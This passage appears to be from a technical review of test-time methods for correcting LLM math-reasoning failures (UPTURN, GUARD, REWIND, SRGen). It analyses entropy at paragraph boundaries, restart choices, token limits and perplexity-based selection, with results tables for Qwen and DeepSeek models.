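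The team tested the choice of restart place by keeping the gate and changing how the model restarts. The alternatives were a completely new solution, the user message with none of the old text, and the user message after a random blank line. Restarting from the learned place worked best on average. No version cut at the highest entropy or the largest rise, so the experiment doesn't show whether a trained network finds better places to cut than entropy does.

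The network also transferred well between models. One trained on a different model's failures gained 17.2 points on average, compared with 18.2 for one trained on the model's own failures. Good places to restart therefore seem to be recognisable from the text, without the probabilities of the model that wrote it. But a crude rule like "cut early" would transfer just as easily, and the team didn't compare the network with a fixed early cut.

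#### The token limit again

Many of the failures that UPTURN corrects are solutions that reached the token limit before finishing. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B used an average of about 7,700 of its 8,192 allowed tokens. Doubling the limit reduced UPTURN's gain for that model from 14.1 to 5.3 points, and tripling it eliminated the gain for both Qwen3 models.

A DeepSeek model gained the most, 30.3 points at the original limit and 7.0 at three times that limit. For this model, the inserted markers also open and close an empty thinking section, so it goes straight to writing out a solution. This and the word "concisely" make UPTURN look partly like GUARD's stopping rule, which also gets the model to finish.

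### Entropy at paragraph boundaries

UPTURN considers only the breaks between paragraphs, and GUARD only the tokens that follow them. To justify this, Jeon and colleagues measured entropy throughout wrong solutions to AIME 2024 and 2025 problems. The last column below is an estimate of what chance alone would give:

| Model | Mean entropy at boundaries | Mean entropy elsewhere | Boundaries as a share of positions | Share of the most uncertain 5% near a boundary | Expected by chance |
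|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.62 | 0.29 | 2.0% | 18% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.27 | 2.0% | 19% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 0.31 | 3.2% | 35% | 16% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.81 | 0.41 | 2.6% | 22% | 13% |

Between 18 and 35 per cent of the most uncertain tokens are within two tokens of a boundary. Boundaries make up only 2 to 3 per cent of positions, but the five-token windows around them cover 10 to 16 per cent of the text, so the most uncertain tokens are about twice as common there as chance would predict. The other 65 to 82 per cent of these tokens are in places GUARD does not check.

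The table contains no outcomes, so it can't establish the team's conclusion that every boundary is a forking point. The earlier measurements of scaffolding suggest that some of the entropy at these boundaries concerns only wording, such as whether a new paragraph starts with "so", "now" or "let".

The paper also reports an average of 11.3 possible cuts per failed solution in training, with a median of 5, which is hard to reconcile with the table. If 2 per cent of positions are boundaries, a solution of 8,000 tokens should have about 160. The table may count breaks that UPTURN doesn't consider, such as those where the tokeniser merges a full stop with the blank line.

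Cutting at blank lines is still practical because a program can find them without running the model again, and the kept text always ends with a complete paragraph. Cutting at the point of highest entropy could leave half a sentence.

### When the least uncertain branch is wrong

GUARD keeps the branch with the lowest entropy, REWIND tends to accept rewrites that leave the model less uncertain, and SRGen reduces entropy directly. All three rely on a more certain continuation being more likely to be right. This can fail, as in the worked example where answer entropy falls to zero on the wrong answer. Suppose one branch gives 25 × 12 as 325 and subtracts, with an average entropy of 0.05 nats, while another checks the product another way and averages 0.30. GUARD would keep the first. It would also favour a branch that repeats earlier text, since repetition is easy to predict.

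Results from Ding and colleagues suggest that this happens most on hard questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered each MATH-500 question 20 times. On questions that produced both right and wrong answers, the wrong answers had higher average entropy than the right ones 88 per cent of the time, which supports using entropy to judge answers. But the entropy of wrong answers was highest on questions the model usually got right, and tended to fall as its success rate fell. So entropy is best at detecting mistakes that another attempt would probably fix anyway.

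One of REWIND's baselines tests selection by confidence on complete solutions. The model wrote ten, and the team kept the one with the lowest perplexity:

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA | Formal fallacies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, temperature 1 | 61.4% | 48.1% | 26.8% | 63.7% |
| Lowest perplexity of ten, temperature 1 | 81.9% | 73.0% | 32.3% | 65.7% |
| One solution, temperature 0.25 | 75.9% | 66.8% | 34.7% | 71.2% |

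Selecting by perplexity gained 20 to 25 points in mathematics but only 2 on a test of whether arguments are logically valid. A single solution sampled at a lower temperature did better than selecting by perplexity on that test and on GPQA. Much of the gain in mathematics may come from rejecting solutions that high-temperature sampling had spoiled with stray tokens. If so, the gain is little evidence that perplexity helps in choosing between two fluent arguments.

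UPTURN's gate differs in that it was trained on solutions labelled right or wrong. Among solutions that reached an answer, its AUC averaged 0.96. Ding and colleagues found an AUC of 0.75 for a solution's average token entropy, although on a different model and set of problems. When the gate picked one of 32 uncorrected solutions to each problem, its pick was right on 52.0 per cent of problems, and only 53.5 per cent had any right solution among the 32. Some of that success must come from rejecting solutions that ran out of tokens before answering. The gate also needs a final answer to read from, so it can't yet choose between 200-token branches as GUARD does.
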